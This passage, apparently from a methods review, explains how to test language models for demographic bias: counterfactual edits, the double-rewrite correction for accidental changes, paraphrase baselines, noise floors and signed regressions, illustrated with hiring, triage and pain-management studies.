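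The effect was hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models reasoned before answering, but it came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all settings, the differences reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's text, a possible cause of this direction, made little difference. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's group.

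*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found a similar direction using real job postings. The only 2023 model it tested favoured White candidates by 2.12 points, while later models showed either no gap or a reversed one. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, because it came from tests that used different models and left out the company details that had changed Karvonen and Marks's results.

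Karvonen and Marks did not check whether the longer prompts made the test harder to recognise, so the added details may have changed the result for some other reason. Their setting was also only partly realistic, because most prompts lacked the detailed job description that any real recruiter would have. Adding one might change the gap again, in either direction.

### Matching the test to the claim

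If results depend this much on the setting, a tester has to decide which setting her claim is about. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, propose choosing tests by ecological validity, which they define as how closely a test matches the task in the research question. By this definition, whether a text counts as natural depends on the task. Short invented sentences about doctors and nurses are a valid test of how a model interprets pronouns but a poor test of how it ranks job applicants.

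Bias tests can be sorted into three levels. Association tests measure links between words, such as "surgeon" and "he". Tests of task-dependent decisions give the model a defined but artificial choice, such as which of two pupils is bad at maths. Tests of naturalistic output imitate what users actually ask for, such as a cover letter. The tester settles the scope of the project, then writes a narrow question and decides what the result should imply before picking a test.

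Morehouse and colleagues try this on 24 tests of gender bias. To test whether models link occupations with gender, they keep the 12 association tests and then narrow these to two. To test whether models can disadvantage job candidates, they start from the seven naturalistic tests and choose those on interview answers, cover letters and résumés. The choice affects the result, because earlier work had found strong bias with the association tests and little with the job materials.

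Morehouse and colleagues accept that a tester can test a model directly on its task when it has one narrow use, but argue that nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model. Simpler tests would then have to predict the results of realistic ones, and there is evidence that they don't. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares three simple tests of gender and occupation with three realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories, on seven models. A developer who chose the least biased model by the simple tests would have picked the least biased one on the realistic tasks no more often than by chance, though seven models are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

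The levels are also too coarse to guarantee a realistic result. Morehouse and colleagues count a published résumé test as naturalistic and cite it as finding no significant bias. Karvonen and Marks started from the same test and found a gap after adding just a few paragraphs about the employer. So "naturalistic" has to mean close to a particular deployment, including its instructions and usual documents.

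### Where control and realism conflict

A tester can add much of this realism and still run a controlled comparison, because the added text is the same in both versions. In Karvonen and Marks's prompts, the company details stayed the same when the candidate's name changed. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) built their test from real freelancer profiles and project descriptions, and systematically varied the candidates' attributes.

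The conflict begins when signs of the attribute appear throughout the document, as they do in the Ellis note with its pronouns, wife and brother. A template avoids the problem by leaving those details out. A tester could instead compare unedited notes about real men and real women. Every text would be authentic, but the patients would also differ in age, illness and much else, so she couldn't attribute a difference in urgency to gender.

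A human edit of a real note lies between these extremes. The editor keeps the abbreviations, the gaps and the black stools, and changes only what the patient's gender requires. This reduces control somewhat because editors make different choices, as PANDA's workers often did with the same sentence. It also reduces realism somewhat, because the edited note describes a patient who never existed and notes that can't be edited sensibly drop out of the sample.

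The main drawback of edited notes is that they provide few pairs. If the true flip rate is 2%, a set of 200 edited notes will contain about four flips, too few to tell which group they disadvantage. Templates can supply thousands of pairs for that purpose. The edited notes are more useful for checking whether the model's scores differ between groups by roughly as much on real documents as on templates.

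## Unintended edits and the double-rewrite correction

Language models could end this shortage of pairs by producing thousands of edited notes. But a model told to change only the patient's gender often changes something else too, and the tested model may react to that instead. Testers can look for pairs with such changes and discard them. They can also have the editing model rewrite each text a second time, which under some conditions removes the error from the average.

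### What models change by accident

Most off-target changes belong to one of five types, shown here with invented examples from the Ellis note:

| Type of change | Example in the woman's version |
|---|---|
| Corrected spelling or layout | "cehst pain" becomes "chest pain" |
| Different length or tone | "has had chest pain" becomes "has unfortunately been suffering from chest pain" |
| Added or lost fact | Her age disappears |
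| Stereotyped detail | "her shift" becomes "her shift at the nursery" |
| Trace of the old attribute | The note still mentions a beard |

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o nearly always fixed typos when rewriting text, whichever attribute it was supposed to change. Its other unintended changes were less predictable. Told to make a film review begin with a vowel, it changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", which also changed the meaning. When the text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it.

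Even when a model rarely changes any given fact, many of its rewrites can contain at least one changed fact. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) used a model to turn the records of children with suspected appendicitis into first-person accounts. The researchers checked about 20 clinical details in each of 31 accounts and found 21 deviations, or about 3% of the details, but these affected 17 accounts, more than half of the sample. The model was not asked to change anyone's demographic group, so the rate may differ for rewrites that do.

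Some unintended edits depend on the group. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor examined decision prompts from DiscrimEval. A language model had written the versions for different people and varied other words as well. Christian and Mazor took sets of five prompts that should have differed only in race, deleted the race word and corrected "a" and "an". The five texts were still not identical in 1,729 of the 1,890 sets (91.5%).

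A single typo makes a set fail that comparison, so 91.5% overstates how many sets differ in substance. But some did differ in substance. In one scenario about a 60-year-old military recruit, the text described the Black woman as "young", the white woman as "elderly" and the Asian man as "not traditionally young". These descriptions don't follow a clear stereotype, but they could still affect a recruitment decision. Other changes do seem to follow stereotypes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) cites earlier work in which altering a model's internal state to change the gender in biographies also changed the people's professions.

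The opposite problem is that the model changes too little and leaves traces of the old attribute, as LaMDA often did with the comments about Islam. Word-swap programs leave traces too. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026) describes a program that swaps the genders in novels. A reviewer read all of *The Great Gatsby* and edited about 38 of its 3,407 sentences. Some of these edits addressed indirect signs of gender, such as cheekbones mentioned in connection with shaving, rather than missed words.

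### How a softened symptom passes for bias

Suppose a model rewrites the original note as "Ms Ellis, 54, has had some discomfort since her shift ended; her husband drove her in." The sentence reads well and every gender word is right, but the model has replaced "chest pain" with "some discomfort", which is milder and omits the location.

Suppose the triage model's scores don't depend on gender. It gives an urgency score of 0.80 to any 54-year-old with chest pain and 0.60 to any 54-year-old with some discomfort. The tester sees 0.80 for Mr Ellis and 0.60 for Ms Ellis, and wrongly concludes that the model scores women as less urgent. Even if the rewriting model softened the symptom in only one note out of ten, the women's average would fall by 0.02.

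Collecting more pairs would not help. The estimate would become more precise, but it would settle on the wrong value.

### Comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

Reber and colleagues developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) to correct this kind of error when measuring what reward models respond to. The same arithmetic works for any model that returns a score.

Write f(x) for the score of text x, and Re(x, w) for a rewrite of x that gives the attribute the value w, here 0 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let x(w) be the perfect version, which differs from x in nothing but the attribute. The rewrite error is

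ε(w) = f(Re(x, w)) − f(x(w)).

The tester can't calculate this error, because she doesn't have the perfect version. Nor can she observe the true effect of the attribute, τ = f(x(1)) − f(x(0)). With a note about a man, the usual method compares one rewrite with the original:

single-rewrite estimate = f(Re(x, 1)) − f(x) = τ + ε(1).

The whole rewrite error ends up in the result. RATE instead has the model turn the woman's version back into a note about a man, and compares the two rewrites:

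double-rewrite estimate = f(Re(x, 1)) − f(Re(Re(x, 1), 0)) = τ + ε(1) − ε(0),

where ε(0) is the error in the version that has been changed back. If the two errors have the same average, they cancel. For an original about a woman, the tester goes through the same steps in the other direction and still subtracts the man's score from the woman's.

In the Ellis example, the second rewrite might be "Mr Ellis, 54, has had some discomfort since his shift ended; his wife drove him in." The model can't restore "chest pain", because nothing in the woman's version mentions it. Both rewrites score 0.60, so the estimated effect of gender is correctly zero.

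Reber and colleagues give a real example from a film review full of typos. The attribute was whether the review began with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Contains typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

With one rewrite, the effect of beginning with a vowel appears to be −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. With two, it is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The false effect came entirely from GPT-4o correcting the typos without being asked.

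The second rewrite roughly doubles the work but is seldom expensive. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

### The two assumptions behind the correction

The proof divides everything in a text into three parts: the attribute W, features Z that a rewrite never alters (such as the topic), and features ξ that it may alter (such as spelling). It relies on two assumptions.

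One assumption is that the altered features do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The model may fix typos always or only sometimes, but it must fix them equally often whether it is writing about a man or a woman. Formally, both rewrites draw ξ from the same distribution.

The other is additivity. The score must be a sum of two separate parts,

f = g(W, Z) + h(ξ),

so that a typo costs the same number of points whoever the text is about. The average double-rewrite estimate for a given text is then

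g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + E[h(ξ₁)] − E[h(ξ₂)],

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the altered features in the first and second rewrites. Because both come from the same distribution, the last two terms cancel and only the effect of the attribute remains.

If both assumptions hold, scores are bounded, and the texts are a random sample that includes both groups, the theorem guarantees that the estimate is right on average. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many texts halves it. The result holds for originals with the attribute, for those without it, and for all originals together. Reber and colleagues stress that these conditions are only sufficient. They offer the theorem as proof that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer, which was not obvious beforehand.

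The guarantee covers the mean score difference but not the flip rate. Suppose rewriting randomly raises or lowers each score by 0.05. These errors cancel in the mean, but they can still push scores near the threshold across it and change the verdict. A second rewrite may add flips, since both texts now contain random errors.

### Two experiments with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested the method on real data that they had altered so that they knew roughly what the right answer was. They compared the double rewrite with the single rewrite and with a naive method, which takes the average score of unedited texts with the attribute and subtracts the average score of unedited texts without it.

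In the first experiment, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then gradually raised the share of misspelt words. The true effect of the first letter should have stayed near zero throughout. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The second experiment used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model to test whether longer reviews received more positive scores. The researchers drew samples from about 9,000 reviews at a time, with length and sentiment increasingly linked. The share of positive reviews that were long ranged from half to all. As the link grew stronger, the naive estimate rose sharply. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward.

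The typo experiment gives the more impressive result, but its planted error suits the method unusually well, because GPT-4o corrects typos almost every time, whichever direction it is rewriting in. In the length experiment, the second rewrite made only a small difference.

One rewrite is enough if every rewrite adds the same error ε and the test uses equal numbers of notes originally about men and women. The men's notes then give an estimate of τ + ε and the women's notes give τ − ε, so the errors cancel and the average is τ. A second rewrite matters when the tester starts only from notes about men, or when the model tidies one group's notes more than the other's.

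### Why demographic rewrites are harder

Reber and colleagues studied sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite on answers that were longer, more structured, more flattering, vaguer or heavier in jargon. Neither study changed which group a person in the text belonged to.

The direction of a rewrite can matter even for length. In one example published by Bharadwaj and colleagues, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise is rewritten to be longer, and the new version adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and that doing so lowers cortisol. A model tends to add facts when it lengthens a text and remove them when it shortens one, so the two errors are unlikely to cancel.

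Stereotypes could cause the same problem in demographic rewrites. Suppose the rewriting model softens "chest pain" only when it writes about a woman. It leaves symptoms alone when it writes about a man, including any it softened earlier. The triage model still ignores gender:

| Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, chest pain: 0.80 | Woman, discomfort: 0.60 | Man, discomfort: 0.60 | −0.20 | 0 |
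| Woman, chest pain: 0.80 | Man, chest pain: 0.80 | Woman, discomfort: 0.60 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Average | | | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The second rewrite has moved the error from the men's notes to the women's without reducing it. It could also make the estimates worse. If the model changed "discomfort" to "chest pain" whenever it wrote about a man, the double-rewrite estimate would be −0.20 in both rows.

A tester should therefore report the estimates for the two starting groups separately. A large gap between them, as in the table, is a warning of error, although it can also arise because the men's and women's notes describe different illnesses. A small gap doesn't rule out an error that affects both estimates equally.

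Additivity can fail as well. Suppose the rewriting model softens every note, whatever the patient's gender, and the triage model scores the results like this:

| Symptom | Man | Woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| Some discomfort | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The double rewrite gives a gap of −0.10. This is a real difference in how the triage model treats men and women with vague symptoms, but it is five times the gap on the hospital's original notes.

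The method also needs an original that clearly has one value of the attribute. In one sample from Reber and colleagues, a friendly answer about bouillabaisse was labeled negative in the data. GPT-4o's positive rewrite called the soup "wonderful", and its rewrite back to negative called it "disappointing". The original received a reward of 0.100, the first rewrite 0.102 and the second 0.051, so the apparent effect of sentiment was 0.002 with one rewrite and 0.052 with two. A similar problem arises with a triage note that doesn't mention race. If the model rewrites the note to describe the patient as Black and then as white, the second rewrite contains a racial label that was not in the original.

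### Checking for off-target changes

These failures don't show up in the final estimate, so the tester has to examine the texts. The prompt in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) forbids new facts and stereotypes, but someone still has to check the model's output for them.

The easiest check is a program that lists every word that differs between the two texts. The tester approves a list of expected changes, such as "his" to "her", and the program sends any others to a reviewer. In the softened Ellis note, it would flag the change from "chest pain" to "some discomfort". It should also record the share of words changed, since a rewrite that replaces a third of the note has probably changed more than the patient's gender. The program won't find words that should have changed but didn't.

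Other programs can measure particular features, such as length, spelling errors, politeness or the severity of symptoms. Comparing these features between the men's and women's versions is useful because the double rewrite can cancel changes that affect both equally. If the women's versions mention milder symptoms on average than the men's, the rewrites violate the direction assumption.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use a broader check of this kind. They make an edited version of each text for every value of an attribute, such as gender in a biography. A language model then estimates how probable each version is. With two versions, the weight of the woman's version is

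weight = P(woman's version) / (P(woman's version) + P(man's version)).

A median weight close to 0 or 1 across many texts may mean that one group's versions are consistently longer or less fluent. It can also arise because that group appears more often in the training data, so Matton and colleagues treat it as a reason for caution, not proof of bad editing.

The double rewrite also provides another check without extra work. If the model had changed only the attribute, changing it back would restore the original score. Reber and colleagues found that scores for a set of chat answers shifted noticeably after two rewrites, which showed that something else had changed. But a score that returns to its original value doesn't prove that the first rewrite changed only the attribute, because a model that adds a stereotype when it rewrites a text to be about a woman may remove it when it rewrites the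 text back to be about a man.

Human reviewers can judge changes of meaning that programs miss, if the questions are specific enough. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), three annotators compared 60 prompts with rewrites in language associated with women or men. They rated how well each pair preserved the task, from 1 (fundamentally different) to 5 (identical). That scale suits requests for emails and job applications. On a triage note, a reviewer might give a rewrite that says "some discomfort" a 4 because the task is still to assess the same patient. Reviewers would notice the change if they had to confirm specific facts, such as the symptom, its location and when it began. They should not know which version is the original.

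The checks must be stricter when the effect is smaller. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to find what distorts language models' judgements, makes this point mathematically. Some errors can remain, but they must be small compared with the intended change. An average error of 0.02 hardly matters if the true gap is 0.20, but it could account for all of a gap of 0.02.

Careful human edits can show how large the average error is. The tester has people edit a random sample of the notes and scores their versions alongside the model's rewrites of the same notes. The mean of

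f(model rewrite) − f(human edit)

estimates how much the model's extra changes move the score. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.10, a sample of 200 notes gives a standard error of 0.10/√200, or about 0.007. That is enough to detect an average error of 0.02 but not one of 0.005. The human edits need checking too, as the audit of PANDA showed.

A tester can avoid free rewriting when the data allow it. Young and Matthews changed the patient's gender and name in their triage cases but kept the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies fixed, so "chest pain" could not turn into "discomfort". *DeVisE* (2025), a test of medical models, took patients' demographic details from structured hospital records and used a language model to extract their vital signs from written notes. A manual check found errors in about 5% of the extracted vital signs and none in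 the demographic replacements.

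## Telling a demographic effect from ordinary sensitivity to wording

Even if gender words are the only difference between two texts, a changed answer doesn't prove that the model treats men and women differently, because a harmless rewording might have changed it too. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues measured both effects. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and left out those in which the patient's gender matters clinically. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of one model's answers, while paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%.

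A tester who had run only the gender swap might have reported that the model's diagnosis depends on gender in one case out of seven. The paraphrase baseline suggests that many of these answers were sensitive to wording in general. The difference of 0.8 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). That p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true difference could plausibly lie between −1.8 and 3.4 points.

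The model had 8 billion parameters and was trained to imitate the full-sized DeepSeek-R1. A version with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a significant difference. So there is evidence of a small gender effect in the larger model but not in the smaller one, even though the smaller one changed its answers twice as often.

### Why every edit is a compound treatment

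A tester can change a patient's gender only by changing words. She could replace "Mr" with "Ms", "54M" with "54F", or the first name with a new one. Each choice also affects how common the words are, how the model splits them into tokens and how well they fit the rest of the sentence. Any of these could change the model's answer.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with treatments that come in several versions. They can speak of "the effect" of a treatment only if every version would have the same effect, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. Yang and colleagues argue that text edits break this assumption. Every edit is a compound treatment, because it introduces a particular wording along with the new attribute. If a drug comes only as a syrup, researchers give a comparison group the syrup without the drug. A paraphrase serves the same purpose in a bias test, because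 it changes the wording without changing the attribute.

The comparison is looser than in a drug trial because a paraphrase and a gender swap change different words. The paraphrase measures how strongly the model reacts to harmless edits in general. The double rewrite by Reber and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because it cancels an editing model's accidental changes but leaves the gender words in place.

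### Matching the paraphrase and measuring the change

The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the demographic edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of medical cases, 6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about whether the patient could manage at home changed. When they paraphrased 60%, 14% changed. They therefore had GPT-5.2 rewrite each text until the share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the share changed by the gender swap. If 50 attempts failed, they kept the closest version that did not exceed the target. In one case, a 28-year-old woman has a "somewhat intense ache" in her arms when she sneezes. The gender swap changes one token of 58, and so does the paraphrase, which replaces "somewhat" with "fairly".

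The next step is to measure how far each edit moves the model. To catch changes that don't cross the threshold, Yang and colleagues also compare the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. Write P for these probabilities on the original text, Q for those on the edited text, and M for the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k)),

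where k runs over the answer options. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For a yes-or-no question, two shifts of ten points give:

| Probability of "yes" before | After | Answer changes? | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | no | 0.021 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | yes | 0.007 |

The shift that leaves the answer alone has the larger divergence, because the probability of "no" has tripled.

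Each text then has one divergence for the gender swap and one for the paraphrase. The tester subtracts the second from the first and uses a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. Pairing removes much of the variation between texts, since a borderline case will probably have a large divergence for both edits. Yang and colleagues run similar tests on four other measures, including the flip rate.

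### How equal flip rates can hide a bias

None of these measures shows which way the answers moved. Suppose a tester has 200 notes about men. She makes the patient a woman in one set of copies and paraphrases the notes in another, with these invented results:

| Edit | "Urgent" becomes "not urgent" | "Not urgent" becomes "urgent" | Flip rate | Net change in "urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient becomes a woman | 18 | 2 | 10% | −8 points |
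| Paraphrase | 10 | 10 | 10% | 0 |

The model's labels flip no more often when gender changes than when wording changes. The divergences could also be equal, if the model's outputs moved just as far on both sets of copies. But when the patients are changed to women, 18 lose the label "urgent" and 2 gain it. If flips were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in 10,000 trials.

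To detect an effect of this kind, Yang and colleagues fit a regression that keeps the sign:

yᵢ(gender swap) − yᵢ(paraphrase) = β·dᵢ + error,

where y is the model's score for a text, and d is +1 if the swap made the person a woman and −1 if it made the person a man. A negative β means that becoming a woman lowers the score. Swapping in both directions has a further advantage. If paraphrases raise every score a little, this adds to β in one half of the texts and subtracts from it in the other, so it cancels when the halves are equal.

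### Checks with a known answer

A test this strict might never find an effect, so Yang and colleagues ran a positive control, where they could predict the result. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, respectively, far above the paraphrase baseline on every measure.

As a negative control, they asked the same question but made the patient one year older. Four of the five measures showed no significant effect on the smaller model. The fifth, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was marginally significant at p = 0.046, which is about what chance would produce across several tests. The larger model showed little effect.

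The positive control is easy to detect because it reverses nine answers out of ten, far more than anyone would expect from a real bias. Simulations with smaller effects were more informative. The two divergences reliably detected moderate effects, but the flip rate detected them hardly more often than it gave false positives.

### What remained after the paraphrase comparison

Yang and colleagues then revisited four datasets. "Tests" in the table counts each combination of edit, question, measure and model.

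| Dataset | Models | Edit | Result against matched paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb, 100 medical cases | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Gender swapped or removed | 0 of 60 tests significant |
| MedPerturb, same cases | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Hesitant or colourful style | 5 of 60 tests significant |
| DiscrimEval, 70 decisions | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Gender, race or age | 0 of 14 contrasts significant on either model |
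| Q-Pain, 50 pain cases | GPT-2 Large, Qwen3-8B and 32B | White man becomes Black or Asian | 0 of 6 regressions significant |
| Bias in Bios, 4,472 biographies | Qwen3-8B and 32B | Gender swapped | Shifts of −0.52 and −0.49 log-odds |

MedPerturb is a 2025 dataset by Gourabathina and colleagues, who had reported that changing gender and style influenced models more than medical experts. Its questions are whether the patient can manage at home, should be seen in person, and needs resources such as laboratory tests. All five significant results came from the smaller model with the colourful style, which adds exclamations and words such as "really". These results may be slightly inflated, because colourful rewrites often change more than half of the tokens and some paraphrases changed far fewer. For the gender edits, 196 of 200 paraphrases matched their target.

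The biographies gave the clearest positive result. The models had to decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse, from a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each job. Changing the person from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 38%. Few cases were that close, so the gender swap changed answers only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. A tester who counted only changed answers could have dismissed a bias that the regression clearly detected.

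The null result on DiscrimEval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five measures ignore direction. They show only that paraphrases moved the answers about as far as demographic changes did, and as in the invented example, equal movement could hide a consistent preference. Changing the reference person from a white man of 60 to a Black man of the same age raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a favourable answer by an average of 1.00, enough to raise a 50% probability to 73%.

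Yang and colleagues did not use the signed regression here because every contrast starts from the same person, so no swaps go in the opposite direction. A tester could still compare the average signed shift after the change of race with the average after the paraphrase. Whether the 1.00 would pass that test depends on how much the shift varied between decisions.

The paraphrases might also have pushed the answers in one direction, as they did in Q-Pain, a dataset of questions about whether to give pain medication to patients of four races and two genders. The 2021 Q-Pain paper found that GPT-2 treated some groups differently, most of all Asian men. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment, five of the 28 comparisons between groups were significant, but four of those five also had a significant paraphrase effect. In 18 of the 28 comparisons, rewording the case was enough to change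 the average probability of refusing medication.

A significant paraphrase effect doesn't by itself rule out a demographic one, since the two could differ in size or direction. The regressions compare them directly. For GPT-2, the shift against Asian patients was a significant −0.087 log-odds relative to text with an irrelevant sentence added, but a non-significant −0.004 relative to matched paraphrases.

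### Why repeated runs set too low a bar

As a simpler baseline, many testers send the same text twice and count how often the answer changes, which gives the noise floor. A flip rate above the floor shows that the edit had some effect. But because the repeat run changes no words, it can't show whether that effect came from the attribute or just from the new wording.

Yang and colleagues compared the two baselines on MedPerturb, asking each question ten times. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than random sampling did, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on any measure. Those 12 include the gender swap on two of the three questions put to the larger Llama model. The two tests use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to two. But Gan and colleagues found a similar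 pattern in newer models, where equivalent wordings changed more answers than repeated requests did.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical model, gave exactly the same answers each time under fixed settings, but changed about 41% of them when the testers inserted details about a patient's demographic group or living conditions. Because repeated runs never differed, a test that uses them as its baseline counts every one of those changes as an effect, including any that an irrelevant detail would also have caused.

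The triage test EQUITRIAGE has the same weakness. Young and Matthews sent each of 500 cases to Gemini-3-Flash twice at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model choose its most likely next word. Only two of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%) differed. Compared with that baseline, the flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8% in the main test seem almost entirely due to the patient's gender and name.

A control in the same paper suggests otherwise. Young and Matthews replaced each patient's first name with another typical of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". This changed 9.9% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, nearly as many as the 12.0% that changed when both name and gender were different.

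The 0.4% noise floor may not apply to DeepSeek, because Young and Matthews measured it only on Gemini, and through a different hosting service from the one they used in Gemini's main test. They also ran all the pairs with the name, age and gender removed. By their description, the two texts in each pair should then be identical, so this would also be a repeat run. DeepSeek gave different answers to 11.9% of these pairs, and Nemotron-3-Super to 63.5%. Young and Matthews don't interpret these figures as noise floors, but if the texts were identical, nearly all of DeepSeek's 12.0% could be noise.

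DeepSeek still shows a bias against women, however. When names, ages and genders were included, more than twice as many of its flips went against women as against men, but without them the flips were evenly split. The imbalance is a net loss for women in about 4.4% of pairs, although the total flip rate barely differs between the two conditions.

### How a real effect disappears into the noise

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain how this can happen. Take a yes-or-no decision, and let p be the probability that the model answers "urgent" to the man's note and q the same probability for the woman's. Two runs of the man's note disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the woman's with probability 2q(1 − q). The expected flip rate between the notes is

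½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)².

The first part is the average noise floor of the two notes. The effect of gender, q − p, adds only its square.

Suppose the model calls Mr Ellis urgent in 50% of runs and Ms Ellis in 40%. The floors, meaning the rates at which two runs on the same note disagree, are 50% for his note and 48% for hers, an average of 49%. The ten-point difference between the patients adds 0.1², or one point, so the expected flip rate is 50%. A tester who had repeated only the man's note would see a floor and a flip rate of 50%, and could miss the disadvantage for women. In DeepSeek's case, a net loss of 4.4 points spread evenly over the patients would add only about 0.2 points to the flip rate, though the formula is approximate there because triage has five levels.

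Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend repeating both versions and testing whether more flips go one way than the other, as in the 18-to-2 example. They also found that one system's floor is a poor estimate of another's, with floors ranging from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models and 16 invented patients. The floor also varied by question. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 2.2% on whether to move a patient to intensive care and 17.9% on whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, though the prompt gave no criteria for that advice. Setting the temperature to 0 eliminated the noise in three of four models they ran on their own computer, but not in one they reached through an online service.

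### What a null result leaves open

A tester who finds no difference from the paraphrase baseline may have used too few texts. MedPerturb has 100 cases and DiscrimEval has 70 decisions. The smaller Llama model also answered yes to 99% of the MedPerturb questions about resources, so changing the gender had almost no chance of altering those answers.

The baseline may also be too high because the paraphrases changed the meaning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning. A doctor might take the "fairly intense" ache in their example more seriously than the "somewhat intense" one. It is medically reasonable for a model to do the same, but the test counts this as sensitivity to wording. The gender effect then has to exceed a real medical effect before the test detects it.

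Another, more basic objection is that a diagnosis that changes with the patient's gender breaks Garg and colleagues' invariance condition, whether or not it also changes with a synonym. If Ms Ellis was denied the bed because of her gender, she is no better off because a different adjective could also have led to the denial.

The paraphrase baseline matters for both explaining and repairing the failure. If a model's answers flip equally often in both directions after any edit, removing gender from the notes won't make its answers reliable, and the fault affects men as much as women. Yang and colleagues say that their framework measures whether a model is especially sensitive to an attribute, not whether its use of that attribute is appropriate, and that a null result does not prove that there is no effect.

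A consistent shift against women is evidence of unequal treatment, even if paraphrasing changes individual answers by more. The tester can detect such a shift more easily if she applies the same rewordings to the man's and the woman's notes and averages the differences, as she would across templates.

### Evidence from newer models

Yang and colleagues tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, the newest from 2025. Their preferred measures require the probabilities of the possible answers, which companies don't disclose for models such as Claude. A tester can estimate these probabilities by asking the same question many times, but this costs more. The flip rate can be calculated from the answers alone, so a tester can use it to compare a gender swap with a matched paraphrase on any model.

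The largest recent test covers newer models but uses repeat runs as its baseline. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models the 50 Q-Pain cases, six new cases, or both. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open model released in October 2026, but not the strongest models of late 2026. They varied race and sex, using either a label or a name, and compared each group with white men.

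None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Changing the identity altered answers slightly more often than repeating the run did, by a median of 0.5 percentage points. The comparisons kept the direction of each difference, so a consistent preference would be detectable even if both altered answers equally often.

The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. On the Q-Pain cases, they could rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a point in rated pain, on a scale from 0 to 10. For the share of patients offered an opioid, the smallest difference they could rule out in every comparison was 16 percentage points, so a substantial bias could have gone undetected. Six differences were significant when the researchers corrected for multiple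 comparisons within each model separately, and all six favoured Black patients. These results don't contradict the bias against women in EQUITRIAGE, since the models, cases and decision were all different.

A neutral word can sometimes do the job of a paraphrase. To check the effect of the group words they had inserted in ComFair, Zhang and colleagues put the word "standing" in the same position and gave all the versions to five models. They measured the change in F1, a score for how well the answers match the expected ones:

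| Inserted word | Average change in F1 | Change beyond "standing" |
|---|---|---|
| "standing" | −0.008 | |
| "White" | +0.025 | +0.033 |
| "Black" | +0.102 | +0.110 |

Inserting a word therefore doesn't by itself explain the effect of "Black". Testing only one neutral word is a limited control, because another might have had a larger effect, but the method takes little effort and the neutral edit matches the demographic edit almost exactly.

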